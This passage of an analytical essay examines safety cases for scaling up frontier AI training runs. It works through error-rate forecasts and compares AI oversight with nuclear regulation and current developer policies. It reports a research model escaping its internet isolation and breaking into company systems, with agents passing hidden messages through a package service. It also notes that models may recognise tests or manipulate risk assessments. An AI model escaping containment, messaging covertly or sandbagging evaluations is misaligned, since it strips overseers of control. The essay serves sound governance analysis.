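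The same numbers show how large a step the case does support. If e is the error per step, success reaches the ceiling when (1 − e)^50 = 0.20, which gives an e of 3.17 percent. If compute rises by a factor of 10^x and errors keep falling at the latest rate, then:

4% × 2.5^(−x) = 3.17%

This gives x = 0.254, so the evidence supports a model with about 1.8 times as much compute (10^0.254), or 2.2 times on the original trend. For a tenfold increase in compute to pass at the latest rate, the 10^26 model would have had to make errors on at least 7.9 percent of steps, and so complete the task in no more than 1.6 percent of attempts. A developer planning an increase this large therefore has to make its case while its current model still fails the task on nearly every attempt.

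Even the figure of 1.8 makes no allowance for measurement error. If the testers ran the 10^26 model 100 times and stopped each attempt at the first mistake, they would see roughly 2,200 steps and 87 mistakes, so the true error rate per step could be anywhere from about 3.2 to 4.8 percent. At 3.2 percent, the model has already reached the ceiling. With 1,000 attempts, the range would be narrow enough to support about 1.5 times more compute.

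Better tools would also use up the margin. If they fixed a fifth of the 10^26 model's mistakes, its success rate would rise to nearly 20 percent.

The ceiling also applies only to a single attempt. Someone who can try ten times with a 20 percent chance each time has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At the 13 percent the developer measured, that chance is 75 percent. A ceiling like this protects people only if failed attempts are expensive or somebody notices them, so the safety case has to state how many attempts it assumes.

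A reviewer could reasonably refuse the run to 10^27 and allow one to 1.5 × 10^26, with a hold point for new tests and a new forecast. Before testing, the developer would have to finish training a copy of the model, because a snapshot from the middle of a longer run often does worse than a finished model with the same compute.

### When the model can do the harmful thing

An inability argument stops working once a model has the dangerous ability in question. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold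 also needs them during development.

The case then has to show that safeguards keep the ability from causing harm. Take the 10^27 model with its 45 percent success rate, and suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of harmful requests at random. About 2.2 percent of attempts would get through and succeed, so a user who can try 100 times would have a 90 percent chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account at the first blocked request, the chance falls to 2.3 percent per account, and the user would need about 30 accounts for a 50 percent chance. The strength of the case therefore depends as much on how the developer responds to blocked requests as on the filter. This is partly why OpenAI combines information from several accounts when it investigates misuse after release.

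The safety case still needs a transfer premise, but the developer now has to argue that safeguards which held for the smaller model will hold for the larger one. Testers can check this for user-facing filters on the finished model before release, but a sandbox has to work during training, before anyone knows what the model can do. OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, but the next model may be stronger than any of them.

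In July 2026, a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol got around the controls that separated it from the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's account describes a common-cause failure, in which one component undermined two barriers. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left messages for one another on an internal service for software packages, and the model reached the internet through the same service. The following month, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

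### What the current rules ask for

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists features that such policies share, including set times for testing and conditions for halting development. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. The policy kept a fourfold trigger until the company rewrote it in February 2026, and also called for a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements made without a new training run.

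Applied to the developer in the example, the rules would work out like this:

| Rule | What it would mean for the step beyond 10^26 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A new assessment at 4 × 10^26, when success would already be about 31 percent |
| Anthropic, now | A recommended "strong argument" once the ability passes a threshold, with no set amount of compute |
| OpenAI | Safety documents before training continues, then reviews before staff use and before release |
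| EU code of practice | A safety margin that allows for the missed forecast |

The 2023 policy addressed the problem in the first row by calling for a buffer, so that warning tests would respond at no more than a sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute. In the example, the warning would have come at about 3 × 10^25, when the model succeeded in only 3.5 percent of attempts. A fixed testing interval is safe only if the buffer is larger than the interval.

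Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, defines its thresholds by what models can do and how people use them. A developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not follow. This is close to a safety case, and it suits a field where nobody can specify the right tests years ahead. Anthropic concedes that people may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment.

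The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, adds that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, prefers honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm.

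A developer can still stop without a rule that sets when to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing release does not by itself limit the size of the next training run.

An illustration in Anthropic's policy helps convert a margin into time. In a normal year, compute might triple and training methods might become three times as efficient, a ninefold rise in effective compute. At double the rate of progress, the rise would be 81-fold. A margin of 1.8 times would then last about three months at the normal pace and seven weeks at the faster one, so a yearly review would be far too slow for the developer in the example.

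In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that would require a developer to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release. Both the model and its safeguards are reviewed before each move to the next stage, and the company can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

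A change in access triggers these reviews. When staff start using a model outside the sandbox, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so a review at that point makes sense. But a run with ten times the compute would still belong to the research stage, so the argument about size would have to go into the documents that OpenAI described in September.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability limits and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. It suggested measuring capability by perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among. Developers can forecast perplexity well, but many abilities do not follow it closely. A perplexity limit would be easier to check than a limit on hacking ability but a worse guide to the danger. The proposal does not specify the first limit or who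 would check that developers keep to it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the bloc's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so it would cover the larger models in the example. Signatories have to decide in advance what level of risk they accept and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, safeguards that fail, and the accuracy of similar past assessments, which here would include the forecast of 5 percent that turned out to be 4.

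The code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not differ in any way that could foreseeably raise the risk. A model with ten times the compute would normally score higher and so not qualify. The lighter requirements are justified only if the earlier judgement was right. Dresden III, for example, matched an approved reactor, so the question about core melts applied to both.

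OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies its processes under the AI Act and a California law. Those processes cover released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight. The framework contains little about a larger model still in training, although many of the decisions about that model's size are made before the framework applies.

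### Where the comparison with reactors is weakest

Critics can fairly object that the nuclear method rests on governing equations, which AI lacks. The emergency-cooling dispute partly addresses this objection, because the NRC there also had only formulas fitted to small tests, and it used the more pessimistic one until a full-size test gave a better answer. A reviewer can do the same with two AI trends by using the more pessimistic one, which in the example allows 1.8 times more compute instead of 2.2.

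The answer is only partial because the German test vessel contained no nuclear fuel, whereas a full-size test of an AI model requires the model itself. An empirical trend can justify a small increase in size, and then another after new measurements, but not a large jump to a size where the behaviour might be different in kind. Barnett and Thiergart add that forecasters of AI abilities have no established track record, and that there may be few generations of models left in which to build one. Developers can cheaply improve that record by training more small models at closely spaced sizes and testing a forecast at each.

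Unlike steel or water, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. The best response is to use evidence that depends less on the model's cooperation. For instance, testers can train a copy of the model to do the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to hide that ability. For a much larger model, this evidence is available only after training, so it can support a decision to release the model but not a decision to start training it.

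AI systems also help produce the evidence. In its policy, Anthropic warns that models might manipulate the results once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, and it asks for very high standards of evidence at that stage. The company's August report includes a review by its own model, Claude, of one of its risk assessments. Such a review may well catch mistakes, but anyone judging the safety case should not count it as independent.

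Another objection is that developers change their training methods along with compute, which undermines the forecast. Unlike a reactor company, the developer can rebuild the small versions using the new method. Training new models with 10^24 and 10^25 operations would take about 1 percent of the compute of a 10^27 run. The developer would then stop changing the method before making its forecast, much as the NRC's analysts froze their computer program before checking it. If the method changes again during the large run, the forecast no longer counts.

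The hardest objection to answer is that developers judge their own safety cases. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. All three belong to the organisation that wants to train the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, with procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

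This is an improvement, since an assessor with inside access can find a failed forecast that a company's summary left out. But the assessor can't withhold consent, as Britain's nuclear regulator can. Anthropic acknowledges this difference in its policy, which concludes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate.

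### Do these cases give false assurance?

Some safety engineers think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that in other industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. In much of the AI literature they reviewed, the safety case is made only at deployment, on the grounds that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

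They also found an AI safety case template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports the claim. Developers often justify using safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is irrelevant if developers do not use the methods behind it.

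This criticism is sound, especially for scale-ups. A safety case written before training can change the size of the step, the training data or the sandbox, while one written afterwards can only affect how the developer releases the model. In the example, the figure of 1.8 is useful mainly because the developer can calculate it before paying for a tenfold run. OpenAI's September guidelines, which concern training, are a step towards writing safety cases earlier.

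Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case into a separate part for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others. That objection could be made against OpenAI's system of stages, although the company reviews warnings from its staff's use of a model before releasing it.

A deeper worry is that writing a safety case makes people reason poorly. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to show that a model is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Safety engineers similarly complain about "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is itself a way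 to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

The example shows how easily a safety case could become paper safety. The developer could truthfully write that its 10^26 model stayed below the ceiling and that its measured error was within one percentage point of the forecast. A reader would find this reassuring and couldn't tell from it that the next model would probably exceed the ceiling. A reviewer can prevent this by requiring the developer to record the ceiling and the forecast before testing, and to calculate the largest step that the results support.

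Another proposed remedy is a risk case, in which someone argues that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But there are still good reasons to have someone argue against the safety case, even if a separate document is not worth keeping. The advisory committee members who asked about core melts in 1966 did this just by asking questions. In the example, a sceptical reviewer would need to ask only what happens at 10^27 if errors keep falling as they did in the last step.
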